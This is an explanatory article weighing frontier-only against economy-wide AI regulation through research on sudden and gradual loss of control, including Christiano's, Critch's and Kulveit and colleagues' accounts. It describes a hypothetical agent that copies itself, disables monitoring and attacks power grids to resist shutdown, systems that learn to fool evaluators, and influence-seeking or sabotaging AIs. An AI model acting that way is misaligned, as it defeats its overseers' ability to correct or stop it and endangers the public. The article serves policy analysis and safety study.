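# Should AI be regulated across the economy, or only at the most capable developers? The case from sudden and gradual loss of control

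## What does it mean to lose control of AI, and who could be regulated?

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or that they keep the formal power to do so but have little remaining influence over how society runs. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. Legislators took it up much later. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both list loss of control among the risks that developers of the strongest models should watch for, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe in a study for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Those rules concern only a few companies, but far more firms and public bodies use AI in their own work, and some researchers think that part of the danger comes from this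 wider use.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. Stix and colleagues compared official and academic definitions and found that they disagreed on how capable the AI would have to be and whether people could regain control afterwards. One US Senate bill would apply the term to a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, defines it much more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

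Sudden loss of control happens when one or more AI systems act against human intentions and quickly cause irreversible harm. Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) run its data centres. The agent copies itself to machines outside the company, switches off the monitoring that would reveal this, and attacks power and communications networks so that nobody can shut the copies down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for such a disaster. The system must have the necessary abilities, it must have a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and someone must have put it where it can do harm.

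In gradual loss of control, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work and decisions that gave them that influence. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. For instance, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens' labour and would have less reason to represent them. The example comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), whose title is also its name for the whole process.

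Researchers also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising it. This distinction is close to the one between sudden and gradual loss but not the same, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists speed as a separate way of sorting the scenarios. Active loss could be gradual if an AI system undermined its operators over years, and passive loss could be sudden if a company gave an untested agent full access to its network in an afternoon.

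The main discussion of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the active kind, and Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* does include gradual, systemic change, in a short passage at the end of its discussion. So a law that mentions "loss of control" may well not cover the gradual kind. Experts also disagree about how likely the active kind is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

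### Targets that stand in for human values

Nobody knows how to write "what is good for people" as a target for a machine, so developers train AI systems, or users instruct them, to increase something they can measure, such as sales, clicks or cases closed. This is what it means for a system not to be optimised for human values, and such a system need not be hostile to anyone. But where the measure differs from what people care about, training pushes the system towards the measure.

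The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which this happened. Researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. A sound measure can also fail if the system learns the wrong lesson from it. Another team trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always in the same spot during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

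Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle loans. If the bank tells it to maximise the share of loans that borrowers repay in the first year, the agent may end up favouring loans that go bad in the second. The bank would consider that a fault. If the agent steers anxious applicants towards the most expensive loan they will accept, the bank may consider that a success. Intent alignment means that an AI system tries to do what its owner or user wants, so it would address the first problem but not the second.

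### From the developer to the loan applicant

Such an agent might read the application form, fetch the credit record, ask for missing documents, and then recommend or make a decision. The bank almost certainly did not build the whole agent itself.

The underlying model comes from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer holds the training data, the finished model and the results of its own tests. It can retrain the model, for example to make it less prone to deception, and it can change the safeguards for all its customers at once. But it sees only part of the bank's business, and does not normally know which applicants failed to get a loan or whether they would have repaid one.

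A second company turns the model into a lending product. Its engineers write the standing instructions, connect the model to credit records and email, and perhaps combine it with other models. This surrounding software is called scaffolding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a system's abilities and risks come increasingly from the scaffolding and the computing power behind it, as well as from the model. The company can read the agent's logs, rewrite its instructions and switch to another developer's model, but it cannot inspect how its current model was trained.

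The bank is the deployer, meaning a firm or public body that uses an AI system in its own work, whoever built it. Only the bank can see who applied, who got the money, who paid it back and who complained. It also picks the agent's target and decides whether to keep the loan officers who used to do the agent's job. Stix and colleagues divide the choices about a deployment into three groups: the deployment context (what the system is for and where it runs), its affordances (what it can reach) and its permissions (what it may do there). They advise giving a system only the permissions its task requires. An agent that checks documents, for example, does not need the authority to pay out money. The bank also decides how much human oversight there is, meaning how far a person can understand, check and overrule what the system does.

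The bank can rarely find a flaw that training has left in the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this a central objection to relying on rules for users, because a deceptive tendency would be in the model before any customer used it, and the model might deceive those customers.

The applicant sees a decision and perhaps a reason. She can correct the form, complain or try another bank, but if that bank's agent runs on the same model, she may well get the same answer.

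No one in this chain sees the whole system. The developer is responsible for finding a hidden tendency to deceive, but the damage that tendency could do depends partly on how much access the bank has granted. For that reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the importance of the setting and the system's access and permissions as factors in active loss of control. It also warns that competition may push deployers to skimp on safeguards that take time or money. Sudden loss of control therefore depends on deployers as well as developers, and gradual loss of control depends even more on deployers. Even if the model were flawless, banks could still choose to hand lending over to agents and stop training people to judge borrowers.

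### Three kinds of legal trigger

Lawmakers who want to regulate any of this must first decide what brings someone under the rules. Lawyers call that condition the trigger.

An entity-based rule applies to a company because of the company's own characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach for frontier AI, offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a year on developing general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten companies in the United States are at the frontier. Once a company is covered, the rules can extend to conduct unrelated to any particular model, such as how it guards its research secrets or vets new employees.

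A model-based rule applies to a model because of the model's own characteristics. It usually relies on a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The compute figure was, as most supporters of the bill agreed, a rough stand-in for "the next generation of models", and no research had shown that danger begins at that level.

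Whether a use-based rule applies depends on how someone uses a system. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, covered AI used in decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to a job or to services such as banking and insurance. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments.

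In the lending agent example, the choice of rule determines who is regulated. The $1 billion spending test would cover the developer of the agent's model but not an ordinary bank. The compute threshold would cover the same developer, but only for models above the threshold, so an agent running on several smaller models could fall outside it. The Texas bill would have covered the bank, even if its lending software were a simple program that only scored applications.

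Entity-based rules are often narrow and use-based rules are often broad, but they don't have to be. American financial regulators already apply different requirements to institutions of different sizes, and legislators could write an AI rule that binds every bank above a certain size. The trigger for a rule also doesn't determine what the rule requires. A statute could use a compute threshold to decide which companies it covers and then regulate everything risky that those companies do.

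### How far the rules could extend

Frontier-only regulation imposes AI-specific safety duties only on frontier developers. Economy-wide regulation also imposes AI-specific duties on deployers and ordinary software makers across many sectors. Lawmakers could choose something in between, for example by covering only large deployers or only the sectors where a failure would do the most harm. Stix and colleagues suggest asking first whether a setting is high-stakes, such as critical national infrastructure, the military or AI research itself.

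A government can decide how many organisations to regulate separately from how much to require of them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts how ministers told existing regulators to oversee the use of AI with a light touch and left the development of frontier models alone. This approach covered many organisations but imposed few new duties. The European Union chose to regulate both development and use. A government could also set different requirements for different groups, with demanding safety tests for a handful of developers and, for everyone else, only a duty to record which decisions they have handed to an agent. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some rules on use but would focus mostly on developers.

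General law applies in all of these cases. A bank that defrauds its customers, or turns them down because of their race, cannot excuse itself by blaming its software, and the maker of a dangerous appliance does not escape product safety law by putting AI inside it. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that many of the harmful uses people fear from AI, such as identity fraud, are already crimes. The argument over scope is about which AI-specific duties, if any, to add. General law has gaps, though. It can be hard to say who is liable for harm that an agent causes, particularly where several agents interact, and gradual loss of control might result from millions of decisions that are each lawful.

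### AI in use in late 2026

A broad rule would reach many organisations, though estimates differ on how many. In the US Census Bureau's survey for late September and early October 2026, 24.6% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, used the same survey to calculate a recent average of 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September, but it relies on spending data from a single company, Ramp. In Britain, the share of businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to Ingham (2026) in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

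Much of this use is shallow, or was until recently. A company that drafts emails with a chatbot has not given up control of anything important. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had so far made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus* describes agents that ordinary users can easily get and that can operate a browser or a whole computer, often with access to the user's email and private files. Some have earned cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. They also make mistakes, and fraudsters can hijack them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the length of task agents can complete unaided doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2026.

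AI rules could cover only the developer, extend to the bank, or include every business that runs an agent. The right choice depends on whether the risk of losing control is real, in its sudden form, its gradual form or both, and on whether covering more firms would reduce it.

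## How could AI that suits each firm move a whole society off course?

A bank may be happy with a lending agent that steers anxious applicants towards expensive loans. Accounts of gradual loss of control try to explain how millions of choices like this, which make sense to the people making them, could leave people in general with little say over where society goes. The accounts differ on whether the cause is the targets that firms give their systems, competition between firms, or the fact that institutions would no longer need people.

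### Getting what can be measured

*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), starts with two tasks that look alike. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he hopes for is harder to learn. No quick result shows whether the advice was good, so an adviser cannot rely on trial and error alone and has to understand the question.

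Christiano gives other examples of the difference between a measurable goal and the real one. Police can reduce reported crimes without preventing crime, and an investor can grow richer on paper without gaining any more control over real resources. Measurable goals were easier to pursue long before computers, and machine learning increases that advantage because it amounts to trial and error on a huge scale.

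Institutions, like AI systems, pursue stand-in targets, which Christiano calls proxies. Profit, for example, is a proxy for the good a company does its customers, and a reasonable one as long as selling something useful is the easiest way to make money. Christiano expects that companies with far more powerful ways of finding profitable strategies will eventually turn to manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. He also expects police forces that want fewer complaints to suppress them. In his account, investors will still own the companies, and some will try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers will only convince them that they have had an effect.

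For a while people can notice such failures, choose better proxies and ban the worst abuses. But Christiano argues that this repair work eventually becomes too complicated for them, so they hand it to AI systems, which again need a measurable target. A country that slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really do get richer for a while and the symptoms resemble ordinary lobbying and corruption.

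The essay doesn't estimate how fast the gap would widen, and the gap could narrow in places. AI might let a bank read every complaint it receives and track how its borrowers fare over ten years, which would make "good for the customer" much easier to measure. The argument holds only if the search for profitable strategies improves faster than the measures do. Christiano doesn't show that this must happen, though it may well, since a bank has more reason to pay for the search than for better measures.

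The second half of the essay describes a sudden loss of control. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence would also score well, because behaving well gets it deployed. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. Any that did arise would stay useful and look harmless until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Then a war or a serious cyberattack might start a chain of failures, and the systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

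Christiano's story assumes that AI is in fairly broad use. If progress is fast enough, he expects much the same problems to arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. Rules for banks and police forces would then do little good, because not much would have happened there yet.

### Automated firms that trade with one another

In Christiano's story, companies go wrong by pursuing a bad proxy. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, focuses more on competitive pressure between companies. His main story begins when technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover they can let it run their staff directly. Firms that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads to nearly every industry.

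The most automated firms work fastest, and they increasingly do business with one another. Eventually a group of materials, construction and utility companies, together with factories whose robots can build almost anything, can keep running without outside input. Critch calls this group the production web, and its human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

At first, everyone else benefits too. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to take legal action against the companies because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the payment records they need to follow what is happening. By the time people agree that the web is against their interests, they depend on it for their basic needs and cannot stop it. It keeps using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which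 people need and machines do not.

Critch argues that a board of directors would allow this because supervision takes time. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the meetings keep its decisions close to what the directors want. But once rival boards have dropped their meetings, the board tells it to act without asking, even if it warns that the directors will like some of the results less. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do so alone, and antitrust law gets in the way of an agreement.

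Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks also automate and keep up with the payments, and governments demand regular reports from the companies. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and the stricter countries either follow or lose significance.

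Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it recovers when someone disturbs it, and agent-agnostic because it does not much matter who carries out which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, she soon catches up, and the group arrives whoever is in front. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than hers. Similarly, correcting or shutting down one company's AI might achieve nothing, because another company would take over its part. Critch wants AI systems with strong preferences against pushing people aside, but he also wants governments and industries to reduce the competitive pressure. He leaves open how much pressure would be tolerable in a given industry.

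Such a process also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI first by whether an identifiable group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. It calls the problem "diffusion of responsibility" when there is no such group.

The production web scenario depends heavily on the assumption that governments eventually fall behind the companies. Critch writes that it does not matter how or when this happens, and he gives no proof that it must. Competition also does not always lower standards, and Critch himself cites policy research on races to the top. Christiano doubts that firms would end up in this position if their AI really served its owners.

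This process could also cause a sudden loss of control. In Critch's fastest version, a company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build trading programs that run themselves. In a little over a year, some of these programs are covering the Earth's surface with factories. The loss of control would begin with many small developers and deployers using a free tool.

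### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues also start from competition, but they ask why economies and governments have served people tolerably well until now. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems run on human labour and thought.
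3. As AI takes over the labour and thought, people lose influence of both sorts, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps unable to feed themselves.

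The claim about bad rewards is close to Christiano's argument about proxies, but the distinction between explicit and implicit influence is new. People exert explicit influence on purpose, for instance by voting for a party, choosing a shop or going on strike. Implicit influence comes from being needed. A government that depends on its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whether or not they ask for it. People rarely notice this influence because no society has ever been without it.

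Some explicit influence also depends on people's work being needed. A strike works because the employer cannot carry on without the strikers. The right to vote doesn't formally depend on having a job, but if AI took over most work, people could keep all their voting rights and still lose the means of making a government respect election results.

### The economy, the state and culture

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces), and about 60% of GDP goes to workers, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues use. Companies therefore produce mostly what households want to buy, and most households have money to spend because they earn wages. If AI did the work for less, wages would shrink, and companies would instead produce for whoever had the money.

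Many economists would object that people can always find some work worth paying for, even if machines are better at everything. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, accepts the principle. But he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in January 2026 that dealing with people might cost more than their work was worth. He said nobody would want to hire a 12-year-old even at a dollar an hour, and in time employers might see adults the same way. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought mass unemployment might take quite a while.

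This part of the argument has a gap. A fall in wages moves influence from workers to the owners of AI companies, who are also people, so it does not by itself take influence away from humanity. For that to happen, the owners would also have to let AI decide what to buy, build and invest in. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose both their jobs and their role in economic decisions, but these are separate steps, and a country could take one without the other.

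Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three hundred years, Duvenaud said, because they needed them and because freedom and private property turned out to be good for growth. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits and defended itself with machines could be just as rich and well armed without educating or consulting its citizens. Duvenaud expects many people without jobs to become full-time activists, since pressing the government for a larger basic income would be their only way to get ahead. Governments would then have a reason to shut them out of politics, and any government that didn't might be at a disadvantage against those that did.

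However, a government's need for its people has never been enough by itself to protect them. North Korea, which Duvenaud mentions as a country whose people have almost no say, needs its workers and soldiers too. In other countries, courts, constitutions and political habits also protect citizens. The argument must be that these protections would not last long once the government had nothing to lose by ignoring them, and that has not yet been tested in any country.

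Culture is the hardest part to define precisely. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as something that evolves, as songs, beliefs and customs compete for attention and people pass on the ones they like or find useful. Until recently, only people made culture and chose what to pass on. Duvenaud expects AI systems to create culture and exchange it among themselves, and people to absorb ideas from machines they talk to all day. He also thinks an old safeguard has weakened, because modern societies are rich enough to survive harmful customs for a long time. Groups with such customs used to die out or adopt better ones, as happened to the Cathars, a medieval sect that by his account rejected both violence and sex.

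His present-day example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its creators know this, but any creator who switches to longer, more useful videos loses part of the audience. Giving every viewer and creator a loyal AI assistant would not change what the market rewards.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture a larger role than the other accounts do. People form their values through culture and use those values to govern the economy and the state, so damage to culture leads to worse politics, then worse economic rules, then faster adoption of AI and more damage to culture. The paper asserts that recommendation algorithms have already changed election results and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites only a 2014 work, which is weak evidence for such a large claim.

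### How losses spread, and how far they could go

A society that saw it was losing control of its economy could try to keep control by law, or by making it shameful to replace people with machines. *Position*, the shorter version of the argument that Kulveit and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, explains why this might fail. Companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to influence both the law and public opinion, and their profits give them the means. Each success gives them more money for the next attempt. If the state takes control instead, the danger may move to the state.

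The links could also work in people's favour. A government that still depended on voters could tax AI companies and fund independent journalism, which would help voters monitor the government. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people would try such measures, but they expect the pressure to replace people to win out, partly because those who resist it fall behind those who don't.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even though they may be living better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Suppose an economy grows to ten times its size while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. Workers as a group earn the same as before, but companies have far less reason to care what workers want. If spending in the rest of the economy also drives up the price of land and energy,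 the same wages buy less food and heating, and the loss starts to become absolute.

People often delegate decisions without losing control, for example when they hire an accountant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence over the direction of society and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. By that standard, a bank that hands all its lending to an AI agent has done nothing irreversible, as long as someone can still change the agent's target or take away its authority.

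In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano described how delegating work to AI might become irreversible. In his scenario, people have delegated the world's work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. Nothing else could do that work any more, and the AI employees could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose undoing it, he said, and nearly all of them would be AI systems.

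### Many small harms and one shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow process that could lead to human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Most discussion of these existential risks from AI concerns what she calls decisive risk, which is close to sudden loss of control. In her accumulative account, many smaller harms gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it would once have survived causes it to collapse.

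Kasirzadeh bases her account on how failures spread through networks. A small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a financial market, and one failed power station can overload the next. Errors may spread between AI systems in a similar way when one builds on another's faulty output. She expects the harms to spread through particular clusters of connected activities, whereas a superintelligent system could affect everything at once. As the damage accumulates, each new disturbance becomes harder to correct.

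She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. None of this ends civilisation, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to act together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

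In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose all their influence without any shock, in a society that is peaceful and growing. But in Kasirzadeh's account, society breaks down, and at the end perhaps no human or machine is in control. The main loss along the way is society's capacity to recover, which crime, propaganda and surveillance can damage even while employers and governments still need people.

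One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more connected. COVID-19, for example, disrupted economies everywhere within months. This explains how a collapse could spread so widely, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards, and the world did recover from the pandemic. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so a government could not yet use her account to tell how much danger it was in. She recommends that separate bodies watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. She also recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI.

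Several of these accounts connect gradual and sudden loss of control. Christiano's chain of failures can only happen in a world that already depends on automation. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people gradually lose touch with their governments and armies, and then a coup or some other rapid seizure of power follows. If they are right, ordinary deployers could contribute to a sudden loss of control by making society less able to withstand a dangerous system, even if they never run one themselves.

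### Whether people would resist

Most of these accounts include little public resistance. Jedlička (2026) makes this his main objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that their feedback loops only ever make things worse, as if people would not react to their own decline. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for protection against AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

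He is right that the scenarios leave out a great deal of politics. His examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had power because the studios needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of power to disappear. They also expect automated security forces to be able to suppress a revolt. Resistance therefore has its best chance while employers and governments still depend on people, and it would have to achieve lasting change in that time.

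### Which steps need AI that can do most human work

Some parts of the mechanism are possible with current systems. Companies already use software to increase whatever they measure, and recommendation algorithms already influence what people watch and read. Duvenaud says gradual disempowerment is happening "in a few small ways". Current systems could also produce some of the propaganda, surveillance and cybercrime in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but not the loss of nearly 40% of jobs.

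AI can also start to displace people before it can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent agents. A loan officer might lose her job to a colleague who handles three times as many cases with an AI assistant. The study counts relying on an AI system's judgement as disempowerment only if that reliance distorts the person's view of reality or leads them to act against their own values.

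The risk that boards stop supervising depends only partly on very capable AI. Critch's automated chief executive would have to run a whole company well for years. But a manager who approves an agent's recommendations without reading them has already given up some human oversight, and this could happen at any bank today.

The larger steps need much more. Labour's share of income would collapse only if AI could do most paid work more cheaply than people. The production web also needs robots that can mine, build and repair. If a state's army automated faster than the rest of its economy, the state could stop needing its citizens as soldiers before it stopped needing them as taxpayers, so they might lose one kind of protection well before the other. Absolute disempowerment needs nearly all of this, and governments would also have to fail for a long time to correct it.

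When executives reported in 2026 that AI had made no difference to employment at their firms, only the early steps were possible. Most of the damage from those steps is still reversible, because companies and governments depend on people who can object. The steps that would make the loss permanent all require AI that can replace most workers, so someone who thinks such AI is decades away can accept the first half of the argument and see little urgency in the second.

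## Would this happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted?

Suppose AI can do most human work and developers have solved intent alignment, so every system tries to do what its owner or user wants. If people would keep their influence in that world, a government could focus on making the few companies that train the strongest models build aligned ones. But if people would still lose their influence, the gradual danger would remain even if those companies obeyed every rule, because it would come from what firms and public bodies ask their systems to do.

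Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer serve people. Christiano questioned this story in the essay's comments in 2021, and researchers have argued since then about whether it would happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

### Why the shareholders would lose

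Christiano asked where exactly a company that served its shareholders would go wrong. Such a company could also be fully automated, trade as fast as its rivals and reinvest nearly all its profits, and its owners could decide later how to spend the money. Competition pushes firms to produce a lot, but it doesn't determine what owners do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, an aligned firm would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories, because its shareholders need them to survive. Long before that, its automated chief executive would explain the danger to the board. It could also seek a deal with other companies, whose systems would have the same reason to make one.

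Critch answered that the boards themselves would give the harmful orders, because each would drop its checks to keep up with its rivals. The AI would be doing what its board wanted, given what everyone else was doing. Critch called this a failure to bargain. He thought technology companies already had strong reasons to make their products obedient, so another researcher would do more good by working out how AI-run companies and countries could reach agreements.

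Christiano considers a system misaligned if it pleases its owners one decision at a time while drifting away from what they really want. This is partly a dispute about the word "misaligned", but another participant in the discussion noticed that it matters in practice how much work it would take to check the system. If a small team could check it in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and the directors made a mistake by dropping the check. If a proper check took a large share of the effort that went into training, the system was badly misaligned from the start. A rule requiring boards to keep their checks would help in the first case, but in the second the remedy would have to come mostly from the developer.

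### What it would cost to stay in charge

An owner who cares about anything besides growth will build wealth a little more slowly than one who doesn't. Christiano thought the difference would be tiny. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of income, and one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on a safe and comfortable life. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the owner's wealth would grow by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, and the share would fall by less than a third.

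But the directors in Critch's story are trying to save time, and delay can set a firm back more than spending does. If human checks cut a firm's growth rate by a tenth, the firm would keep about 40% of its original share over the same period, and it would keep 1% if they halved its growth rate. So the production web depends on human control slowing firms down a lot for as long as they compete. Good alignment makes that less likely, because owners could let the system work at full speed and step in only to decide what to do with the results.

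The disagreement came up again after Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025. In an online discussion, one defender of the paper imagined two groups, each with its own AI. Group A tells its AI to become as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B asks for the same but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender predicted that if only the more powerful group survives, it will be A, and A's people will no longer be in charge.

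Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that B's AI could seek power in exactly the same way and still let its people decide in the end how to use that power. Keeping those people alive would take very few resources, so B would have almost an even chance of winning. Greenblatt then worked out what would change if alignment were still unsolved. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and spends one month on safety. B still finishes first in a third of cases. If that work has a 50% chance of succeeding, B wins with a trustworthy AI in only one case in six.

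Greenblatt expected a company to face this disadvantage once. His opponent expected it to return with every new generation of systems, because even the owner of a perfectly aligned AI does not know that it is aligned. A careful owner gathers strong evidence each time, while a careless one releases the system because it seems fine. This is a better argument than the production web itself because it explains why caution could remain a disadvantage after the technical problem had been solved. It also suggests a remedy, since a rule requiring every competitor to gather the same evidence would remove most of that disadvantage.

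Critch offered a second reason why owners would lose. He imagined two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, a business culture develops that cares only about expansion, and it makes that society more productive. The other society copies this culture to keep up, in steps too small to alarm any regulator. Eventually the growth-minded parts of both societies work together so well that they overwhelm the rest.

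Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation and did not get a convincing one. An American manufacturer that gave its best methods to Chinese rivals would lose money, however much they all valued production. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it, but companies with ordinary owners can make the same kind of deal. This version of the story requires firms that care only about growth to have a way of cooperating that other firms lack, and Critch did not identify one.

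### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch also objected that Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He wrote that research makes systems more aligned, and that nobody should round "very nearly" up to "completely". To illustrate, he pointed out that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10^-44, or almost zero.

The figure can be read as the share of the owner's interests that survives each decision. If every decision loses 0.01% of what is left, half is gone after about 7,000 decisions. This assumes that the losses are independent, that they all move away from what the owner wants, and that nobody ever corrects them. If someone also repairs 0.1% of the gap between the current state and perfect alignment after each decision, alignment instead settles at about 91%, however many decisions follow. If the repairs are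 ten times larger, it settles at 99%.

The number can also mean reliability, the chance that any one decision is sound. A bank whose agent made a million loan decisions at that level would expect about 100 bad ones. The chance of no bad decisions would be 4 × 10^-44, but the bank doesn't need a perfect record. So the arithmetic is frightening only if errors build on one another or a single error is fatal.

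Critch meant it as a warning against careless rounding, not as a model of a company. In his story, corrections might stop because the boards cancel the meetings where they would have made them. But then the argument depends on the cancelled meetings, and the sum adds little. Critch also considered that a sufficiently well-aligned system might move towards perfect alignment without being forced to, but he doubted that many systems would start close enough.

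Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is more hopeful about such self-correction. He imagines millions of AIs, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, doing alignment research for years while gradual disempowerment unfolds. If they are reasonably well aligned, they should make their successors better aligned still. If they are badly misaligned, they may sabotage the work and seek power, which would be a sudden loss of control. Davidson therefore suspects that the middle level of alignment, which makes gradual disempowerment most plausible, would not last.

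Davidson allows for one exception, in which the systems might aim for good scores without caring about the purpose of the research, but not sabotage it either. He thinks people might well notice this but might not be able to fix it. The research would also have to keep pace with the systems, and he himself suggests that alignment could get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and takes on more complex work.

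### Sudden disaster with obedient systems

By definition, intent alignment prevents the kind of sudden loss of control in which an AI system turns against its owner. In the 2021 discussion, Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued that it would prevent most other disasters too. A few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers told them honestly that a race would kill them, they could make a deal because there are so few of them. Shulman compared this to how nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another.

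Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually weaken their control over AI until humanity died out this century. He put the chance of a single takeover of the world at about 3% at most. He did not calculate either figure, and the first is not conditional on anyone having solved alignment.

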